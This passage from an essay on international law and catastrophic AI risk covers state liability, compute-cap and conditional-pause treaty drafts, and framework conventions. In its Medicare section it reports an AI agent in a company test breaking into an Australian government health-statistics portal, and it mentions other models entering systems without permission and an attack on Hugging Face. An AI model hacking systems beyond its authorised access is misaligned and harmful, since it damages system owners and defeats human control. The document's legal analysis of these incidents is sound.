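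A state is responsible once a breach of its obligations is attributable to it, even if no harm has happened yet. The state must end the breach and may have to give assurances that it will not happen again. If the claimant wants reparation, the Court also requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. Where the breach is a failure to regulate AI, the claimant would have to show that proper regulation would probably have prevented the damage, which is difficult if nobody knows which safeguards work.

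Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying for it, or giving what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an apology. States occasionally admit fault. After a 1986 accident at the Sandoz chemical company polluted the Rhine, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry with due diligence.

### Company liability and Vöneky's case for a treaty

A company's liability for its own conduct depends mostly on national law and is separate from the state's responsibility. A company may have to pay even if its government supervised it carefully. If national courts cannot hold the company liable, the government may still be in breach of its own duty. The International Law Commission later drafted separate principles on losses from hazardous but lawful activities. These principles do not affect claims against states for failing to prevent harm.

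Vöneky told Sonntagsblatt that if an AI model caused massive damage and deaths abroad, it would be largely unclear whether the company, the state or both were liable. Courts would have to decide afterwards, and if they held nobody liable, the victims or the public would bear the loss. She wants a treaty to settle liability beforehand. States agreed on liability for nuclear energy and space activities even during the Cold War.

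The treaty could require fault for liability or impose liability without it. Vöneky compares liability without fault to German law on dogs, under which an owner pays for a bite however well trained the dog is. Space law also imposes liability without fault for damage on the ground. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada could claim without proving that Soviet engineers had been careless, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. The same rule for AI would avoid most arguments about foreseeability and due diligence.

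It would also give host governments a strong reason to supervise their developers, but an equally strong reason not to ratify. Vöneky answers that liability creates no unfair competitive disadvantage if it applies to all states equally, but this is true only if the main competitors join. The analogy with space is also imperfect, because states launched nearly all the early satellites, whereas governments would be accepting liability for private AI companies.

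### The Medicare breach

A real incident shows how these rules would apply. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It read internal files and created a small test file on the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported that investigators had found no evidence by late September that the agent had reached anyone's personal information.

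OpenAI's conduct was not that of the United States, so Australia would have to show that the US government failed in its own duty. The damage is a poor basis for a claim, because "significant" harm must be more than detectable and have a real detrimental effect on something like health, industry or property. Australia's deputy prime minister called the incident "relatively minor", as quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. The "physical consequences" limit is another obstacle. A claim under *Corfu Channel* would avoid that limit but would depend on whether the United States knew about the breach, which OpenAI itself did not notice until August.

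Australia would have a stronger claim if it complained about the activity rather than the damage, because the duty of prevention applies to risk, including a small risk of disaster. If companies give agents without normal safeguards access to the internet, one of them might disable a hospital network instead of reading statistics. On this view, the United States owed Australia a system for assessing and supervising such tests. The United States has no federal licensing system for frontier AI, which would be good evidence of a breach if a court accepted that the duty covers digital harm.

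OpenAI could probably have foreseen the breach. The research lab Transluce found that OpenAI's models had already tried to hack a university's digital library and a public data site in May, according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026). Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in the same month. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI could easily have prevented the hacks, for instance by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

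It is less clear that the US government should have foreseen the breach in June. Google did not disclose its incident until September, and Transluce's findings became public the same month. Australia could argue that a diligent government would have required companies to look for such behaviour and report it. The argument is plausible, but to accept it a court would have to find that the United States should have discovered something the developer had missed. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, no host government could call another breach of this kind unforeseeable.

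OpenAI had identified the incident by 12 August. Mynavi News reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention it. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, the company emailed a public mailbox for security tips. OpenAI attributed the delay since August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. Information Age found from documents tabled in parliament that officials did not see the email for almost 36 hours and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

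International law probably did not require anyone to tell Australia sooner. Under Article 17 of the Commission's articles, a state must notify others of an emergency "without delay and by the most expeditious means", but this duty binds states, not companies. The United States could pass on only what it knew, and a minor intrusion that had ended weeks earlier was hardly an emergency. Under the climate opinion, due diligence only "sometimes" implies a duty to notify. This gap in the law would matter far more if an agent were still spreading through foreign networks while its developer spent a month checking the facts.

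States can fill the gap by agreement or through national law. On 24 September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI accidents (Lee 2026, *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*), but that does not help Australia. Australia plans to make AI companies report such incidents. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model (Edison 2026, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*). Existing hacking offences are hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors must prove intention or knowledge. An agent legally has neither, and the company may not have known what the agent was doing.

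Kommersant's *OpenAI извинилась за взлом сайтов правительства Австралии* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since apologised, promised Australia money and technical help for its cyber defences, and undertaken to tighten its own security procedures. These steps resemble the satisfaction and assurance against repetition that a state would offer, but they came from a company and leave open what the United States owed.

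### Harm that leaves nobody to claim

The classic standard of reparation, from a 1928 judgment about a factory at Chorzów in Poland, is that the wrongdoer must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". That would be impossible after human extinction. Liability would also work badly for a catastrophe with many survivors, because the damage could exceed the value of everything the developer owned. A developer that can lose only its assets has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. The deposit that Vöneky and Schmidt propose would at least collect some money beforehand.

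Because responsibility does not depend on damage, another state could argue before any damage occurs that a host government is already in breach, and demand that it start supervising its developers. Under the more detailed procedure in the 2001 articles, a state with reasonable grounds to fear significant harm can ask for a risk assessment and then for consultations. During the consultations, the host state must, if asked, arrange feasible safety measures and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. But it may let the activity go ahead afterwards without the other state's agreement.

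Any state might be able to make such a demand, even one that is not in particular danger. In the climate opinion, the Court held that states owe their duties on emissions to the international community as a whole, so even an uninjured state can call for a breach to end. It based this on the common interest in shared resources such as the atmosphere and the high seas. AI is not a shared resource in that sense, although all states have a common interest in human survival.

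Finding a court would be harder. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has no such acceptance in force. The General Assembly could request an advisory opinion on AI without either country's consent, as it did on climate change, but the opinion would not bind them.

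## Treaties that would stop development: fixed limits and conditional pauses

Under existing law, a government can listen to its neighbours' concerns and still allow a dangerous training run. Several draft treaties would remove that choice. Some ban development above a fixed limit that states agree on in advance, so nobody has to show that a particular model is dangerous. Others let companies continue until a designated body finds the risk unacceptable, then require a pause. A fixed limit stops harmless models as well as dangerous ones. A conditional pause avoids this, but it works only if the body finds the danger early enough and governments believe its finding.

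### Why the drafts start from compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they would prefer a treaty that limits what models can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. A developer does know roughly how much compute a planned training run will take, so a rule based on compute can apply before the model exists.

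For scale, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25, and about 30 had done so by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The limits that drafters and lawmakers have chosen differ by a factor of up to 100,000. Scholefield and colleagues collect many of these limits in their review.

| Draft or law | Training compute (FLOP) | Effect above that level |
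|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10^21 | States must impose safeguards |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban |
| MIRI agreement | 10^22 | Prior approval and monitoring |
| MIRI agreement | 10^24 | Ban |
| Bilge's draft treaty | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models |
| Bilge's draft treaty | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for "systemic risk" |
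| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Reports to the government |

Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Its link with capability is an observed pattern that may not always hold, and researchers disagree about which operations to count. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of data to give it general abilities (pre-training), then refine it (post-training). Running the finished model (inference) also uses compute. A model can do better without extra training if it works on a problem for longer before answering, and a limit on training compute would not account for that improvement.

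### Miotti and Wasil's draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty with two compute limits. Above 10^21 FLOP, the "Danger Threshold", developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits, information security and estimates of the probability of an accident. Above 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", states must prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. The draft makes no exception for existing models, so taken literally it would have outlawed GPT-4, which had already been on the market for eight months.

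Another clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they take. It would cover a dangerous model that stayed under the compute limit, but the only test for human-level AI is human-level performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and some people would say today's chatbots already meet it.

The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti and Wasil expect to fall as algorithms improve. The text does not specify how the parties would make decisions. An international agency would later take over the reviews, and it could lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. But states would promise only to negotiate in good faith to create the agency, so the ban could take effect without inspectors to check compliance.

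Much of the draft's wording comes from arms control treaties. Its promise to negotiate an end to an AI arms race closely follows Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and the right to withdraw if "extraordinary events" endanger a country's supreme interests comes from Article X. Unlike the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons, the draft applies one rule to everybody, as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does in banning chemical weapons for all its parties. That convention also created a standing inspectorate, a step Miotti and Wasil left for later.

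Two of the treaty's technical clauses would cause problems. The first would bring the treaty into force after two ratifications. This avoids the fate of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, but two countries with no AI industry could bring the treaty into force between themselves. The second counts only 32-bit operations. Developers do most of their training at lower precision, so a lawyer could argue that very little of an enormous training run counts under the treaty. Scher and colleagues closed that gap by counting 16-bit equivalents or the total operations in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher.

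### The MIRI agreement and its two-member council

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 has fifteen articles, with a commentary on the precedents for each. They wrote it for the United States and China, with other countries joining later.

Article I forbids parties from developing superintelligence or permitting activities that materially advance towards it. It is modelled on the first article of the NPT, which forbids nuclear-armed states from passing on their weapons or helping others to get them. Four more countries acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. Their treaty therefore also requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building one. They cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology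 before it spreads.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the compute limits without authorisation is trying to create it. In practice, the legal test is whether someone has broken those limits.

Article III makes the United States and China the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each has a veto. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a director-general, whom the council appoints for four years and can recall. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general can act alone to change the compute limits, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

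Scher and colleagues liken the council to the board of governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The comparison is generous, since that board has 35 members and can decide by majority vote. Under the MIRI draft, parties outside the council have no vote, though the council may invite some of them to its discussions. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where AI development happens and that a small council can adapt the rules quickly.

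Article IV requires parties to ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must first give the technical body supervised access to the training code and data, and may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Once it starts, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, so the agreement combines a fixed limit with a conditional pause below it. Runs under 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

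Scher and colleagues propose a separate rule for existing models. Between 50 and 100 had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of these, so they would not try to stop people from running them but would ban further training beyond 10^23 FLOP. The technical body could also exempt uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the main limit.

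The closest precedent for a numerical cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A number leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "dangerous test". But a fixed limit on compute would allow more capable models each year, while a 150-kiloton limit always allows the same size of explosion.

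### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. A training run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP would then match one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is well above the level that only about 30 models had passed by 2025. To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP over the same three years.

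Lowering the limit every year would gradually bring it within reach of small computers, so it would not solve the problem. Articles V to VII put all but the smallest clusters of AI chips under inspection. The largest exempt cluster is equivalent to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table extends their calculation.

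| Years from now | A 10^24 run matches this run today (FLOP) | Limit that holds capability constant (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

After three years, someone with an uninspected cluster could train a model in under a month that now takes two years to train. Governments would have to inspect ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

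Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits would not matter.

The threefold rate is a historical average, and some evidence suggests it is now too low. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, a 33-fold improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a five- to sixfold improvement per year over roughly two years, though techniques that work on a small model may not work on a large one.

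METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was sure that faster growth in compute did not explain the change, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It measured capabilities rather than the compute needed to reach them, so the result does not directly give a new rate of algorithmic progress. As an illustration, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress would square the yearly factor, from three to nine. After three years at that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP today, and a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10^21 to hold capability constant.

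### The limits on research

Because of this arithmetic, Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as training. Article VIII covers better methods of training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across separate sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The technical body decides which of this research governments must monitor and which is banned. States must also stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities.

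The nuclear and chemical treaties are of little help here because they deal mainly with weapons and materials. Most of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are American laws. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. It is unsettled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide the question. A less restrictive precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed to rule out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

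Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". But they argue that models improve through both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. They also think the restriction is enforceable because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview such researchers and track where they work.

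For anyone who accepts the goal, this is a strong case that some limit on research is necessary, but it is less convincing as a case that the limit would stay narrow. A method that makes medical models cheaper to train may do the same for general ones, and the technical body that sets the limit can change it unless the United States or China objects.

### Changing, leaving and lifting the ban

Articles X to XII deal with inspections, disputes and, as a last resort, the use of force. Under Article XIII, the technical body tests models from permitted runs to find out whether less compute is producing more capable systems. If so, it can lower the limits.

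Larger changes need an amendment. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees, even for parties that object, whereas under most treaties it binds only the states that accept it. By joining, a country such as France or India would consent in advance to any amendments the United States and China later made.

Such a country could leave, but Article XV makes withdrawal difficult. It keeps the NPT's "extraordinary events" clause and lengthens the notice from three months to twelve. During that year, the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go further than those of the earlier treaties they looked at. They had in mind North Korea, which left the NPT and later tested nuclear weapons.

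MIRI intends the ban to end one day. A bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The articles of the MIRI agreement contain no conditions for lifting the ban, but Scher and colleagues suggest several in the accompanying paper. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would need a years-long record of solving its problems, and experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence. States would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the technology. This might take decades.

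Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place after the other thought it safe to proceed. Miotti and Wasil's agency would be easier to satisfy, but it would judge its own ability to build superintelligence safely. Evidence would be hard to produce under both drafts, because researchers would have to show that their methods work on systems more capable than any they are allowed to train.

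### A pause that depends on a finding

Companies already pause on their own judgement. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone as a reason for common standards. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues in 2025, would have public bodies decide whether companies must pause.

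Oversight would start at a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues leave the figure to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, Japan and several other countries. The institutes could add other criteria. Crossing the threshold would subject a project to audits without stopping it. The institutes or other public bodies would test the model repeatedly during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check whether the developer protects the model from theft and manages risk properly. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well, and it has no exception for an international laboratory like the one in Bilge's draft.

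Scholefield and colleagues are less clear about who orders the pause. Their abstract gives that authority to an international network of institutes. In their detailed recommendations, the institutes decide that a risk is unacceptable and states then ensure that development stops. The detailed version is more realistic because a government, unlike a network of testing bodies, can order a company on its territory to stop, but it also gives the host government a chance to refuse.

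The proposal is also unclear about what happens when tests are inconclusive. It asks that the institutes "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it calls for a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. With present methods, an institute often could not reach either conclusion.

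The institutes could require developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated limit. For example, the US nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core under 1 in 10,000 a year. Scholefield and colleagues propose no equivalent figure for AI.

A conditional treaty could also use a trigger that tracks AI systems' abilities more closely than compute does. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the industry base common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity improves when algorithms do, so a limit based on it would not go out of date the way a compute limit does.

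However, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity measures only pre-training, and scores depend on the text and on how each model splits it up. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little despite being almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from post-training. A perplexity trigger set just above GPT-4's score could have missed nearly all of that progress.

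### Whether a finding would come in time

Tests for dangerous abilities are immature. Slightly rewording a question can change the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Even a clear test result may not justify a pause. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince politicians and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help, but such a trial would be slow.

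METR's staff spent just over eleven weeks investigating Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, which gives some idea of how long a thorough audit takes. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of at most 1.3 times for the year. Auditors who use such forecasts to schedule their next test could easily run it too late.

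Some dangers also appear before a company has finished a model. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, started from a training environment. Scholefield and colleagues call for tests at intervals during development, but a model could become dangerous between tests. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains its successors.

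Some reformers would first build the means to stop AI development and decide later whether to use them. Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to work with other states on tools that could slow AI development if necessary. In the preferred scenario of MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction*, states would likewise start by building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI, and bring in a "Halt" at some later point.

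*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It), an earlier version of the MIRI agreement, advises against steps that only keep a shutdown possible, because the situation may not become clearer before it is too late. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) likewise urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Scholefield and colleagues accept that early action would be better but suspect that the public will respond only to concrete harm. They therefore want companies to report incidents, so that evidence builds up before a disaster.

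On timing alone, a fixed limit is clearly better because it doesn't require any finding. But it would also stop many models that would have done no harm.

### Who would accept the finding

A safety institute may be able to run its deepest tests only on models from its own country, because those tests need security clearance and access to trade secrets. Other countries would then have to accept its results. China could suspect favouritism if an American institute cleared an American model, or an attempt to hold back a competitor if other countries' institutes demanded a pause for a Chinese model. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, only five organisations that shared the work, so it was unclear whose finding would count.

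The METR report illustrates the problem in a much friendlier setting, since Anthropic had invited METR in. Anthropic had the right to censor confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, because the details could help other developers go faster. As a result, Infobae notes, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. A rival government asked to stop a project worth billions would be unlikely to rely so heavily on an evaluator's judgement.

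Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections, which would reduce suspicion between states. The MIRI agreement goes further by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors to sign off on medium-sized runs. Neither country then has to trust the other's experts, but either can block a harmless run for commercial reasons. A fixed limit avoids most of these disputes because inspectors can measure whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but would have to use their judgement to decide whether it posed an "unacceptable risk".

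Even American auditors currently have little power over American companies. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord stating their belief that each company "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the accord does not legally require the companies to change their behaviour.

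### Lost benefits

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons, according to Common Dreams, are that AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He would slow development instead. Under his proposal for US legislation, the government could block models that independent tests found unsafe, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

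Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models and that the exemptions would allow medical and other specialised systems. In their view, even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than society tolerates from any other technology. But this argument depends heavily on the 10% figure. Somebody who put the chance at one in a million could reasonably think that decades without better general models, and without the medicines they might help to discover, would lead to more deaths than the ban prevented.

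The objection applies less to a conditional pause, which doesn't restrict development until an institute finds a danger. But if institutes kept finding dangers in every frontier model, the pause would restrict development about as much as a fixed limit.

Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a good argument against a pause by one country. Scher and colleagues agree with him on this point. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that bound both countries would answer this objection if both complied.

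### Authoritarian misuse

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to locate every large group of AI chips, watch what people train on them and keep files on researchers. They argue that uncontrolled development is worse, because whoever first built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might gain unrivalled economic and military power, and under present conditions one to ten people might control it. They add that states already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research, and that negotiators could limit the new powers through narrow mandates, transparency and control by several governments.

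The comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see a definite loss of freedom weighed against an imaginary danger. The draft's safeguards are also thin. It protects whistleblowers and confidential information, but only states can use its dispute procedure, so a researcher whom officials wrongly accused of forbidden work would have to rely on domestic courts. In China, those courts would offer little protection against the government.

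The Conditional AI Safety Treaty carries less of this risk because it does not restrict research. It would still require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much compute they use.

### Models that have already passed the limit

Dozens of companies and laboratories would have passed the 10^24 FLOP limit before a ban took effect. Scher and colleagues answer that arms treaties have often set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the MIRI agreement lets people keep running old models and restricts only further training.

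That was a reasonable compromise in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. They warned that if models could do much of the work of AI development, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training. METR's findings suggest that this is already starting to happen. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic came from using AI in development, although the company's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants.

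This also weakens the case that governments could enforce a research ban by tracking a few thousand people. A small team could direct permitted models, running on permitted chips, to do forbidden research. Article VII allows inspectors to look for such research at monitored sites, but Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to tell whether somebody is training a new model than what an existing one is being used for.

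## Framework conventions: general duties first, detailed rules later

Governments that cannot agree on a limit for AI training can still make a treaty that leaves the limit for later. In a framework convention, states first accept general duties and a procedure for adding rules. They then negotiate the details in protocols, which are separate treaties that each state may join or refuse. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, contrast this with the "piecemeal" approach, in which each treaty regulates one issue in detail and sets up no process for further agreements.

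A framework convention normally states an objective, obliges the parties to take "measures" or "steps" towards it, and creates a conference of the parties, a regular meeting of all member states. The duties are vague, but they bind each party whether or not the others comply. Usually only a party to the convention can join its protocols. Some conventions are hybrids, such as the Basel Convention of 1989, whose negotiators set detailed rules for transporting hazardous waste but left liability for a later protocol.

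### The ozone and climate treaties

In March 1985, states meeting in Vienna adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. They had failed to agree on limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that scientists suspected of damaging the ozone layer, so the convention required only "appropriate measures", research and data exchange. The conference also called for a protocol on CFCs, if possible by 1987.

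Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, states adopted the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their consumption of the main CFCs within about a decade, although scientists had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. The parties could tighten the protocol's limits without writing a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed that industrialised countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join.

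The UN climate convention of 1992 has led to progress much more slowly. It set no binding limits on emissions. States adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but it limited only industrialised countries' emissions, and the United States never ratified it. The parties to the convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they usually need consensus. Villalobos and Maas cite research suggesting that the convention's lack of concrete obligations may have contributed to the delay in cutting emissions.

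| Convention (year in force) | Later agreement (year in force) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (1988) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | Under 4 months |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms (2003) | 10 years |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources (2014) | 21 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol (2005) | 11 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Paris Agreement (2016) | 22 years |

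The ozone figure makes the process look faster than it was, because the convention took three and a half years to enter into force and states had already finished the protocol by then. Even so, they went from a vague convention to binding cuts in under four years.

Ozone was also an easier problem than climate change. A few companies made most CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from substitutes, whereas nearly every part of the economy used fossil fuels. AI resembles ozone in that only a few companies train frontier models, and those companies depend on a concentrated supply of chips. But AI developers have no harmless substitute to sell in place of more capable models.

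### Villalobos and Maas on a convention for AI

Villalobos and Maas, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, think a framework convention may be the most achievable option. They worry that states will otherwise split into two groups. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety while keeping the rules light enough to preserve their lead. China might bring countries that felt excluded into a separate treaty that emphasised sharing the benefits of AI and strict measures against its risks. A single convention could contain general commitments on both safety and benefit-sharing, and guarantee every party a place in later negotiations.

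The other main argument that supporters of framework conventions make is about uncertainty. A new technology is easy to control only while its effects are still hard to predict, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Negotiators who fixed every detail now might choose badly, and multilateral treaties are hard to amend. Leaving the details to later protocols would let negotiators wait for better evidence. Meanwhile, ambitious governments could go further than the convention required.

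Villalobos and Maas accept, however, that some governments would do only the minimum. States might ratify the convention and then refuse the protocols containing the detailed rules, and the convention could create an illusion of regulation that makes better solutions harder to pursue. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. These problems matter more for AI than for climate change if AI's dangers are more immediate or harder to repair.

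They propose a hybrid in which the choice between a detailed rule and a general duty depends, for each issue, on how far states agree and how certain the technical facts are. Where agreement is broad and the facts are well established, the convention itself should contain specific obligations, with an institution able to verify compliance immediately. On other issues, it should list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Parties could also make access to their markets, or to some benefits of AI, conditional on compliance.

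Villalobos and Maas suggest that states might already agree to prohibit some highly advanced systems, such as those capable of long-range planning or likely to pursue goals their developers did not intend. The evidence for this is thin, since UN resolutions in 2024 called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which commits nobody to a ban. If the main powers did agree on a prohibition, they could put it in an ordinary treaty. Without such agreement, the hybrid would contain only general duties on the issue that matters most for catastrophic risk. It would still let states bargain across issues. For instance, a country with no frontier developers might accept strict safety rules in return for access to AI.

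### The CIGI proposal

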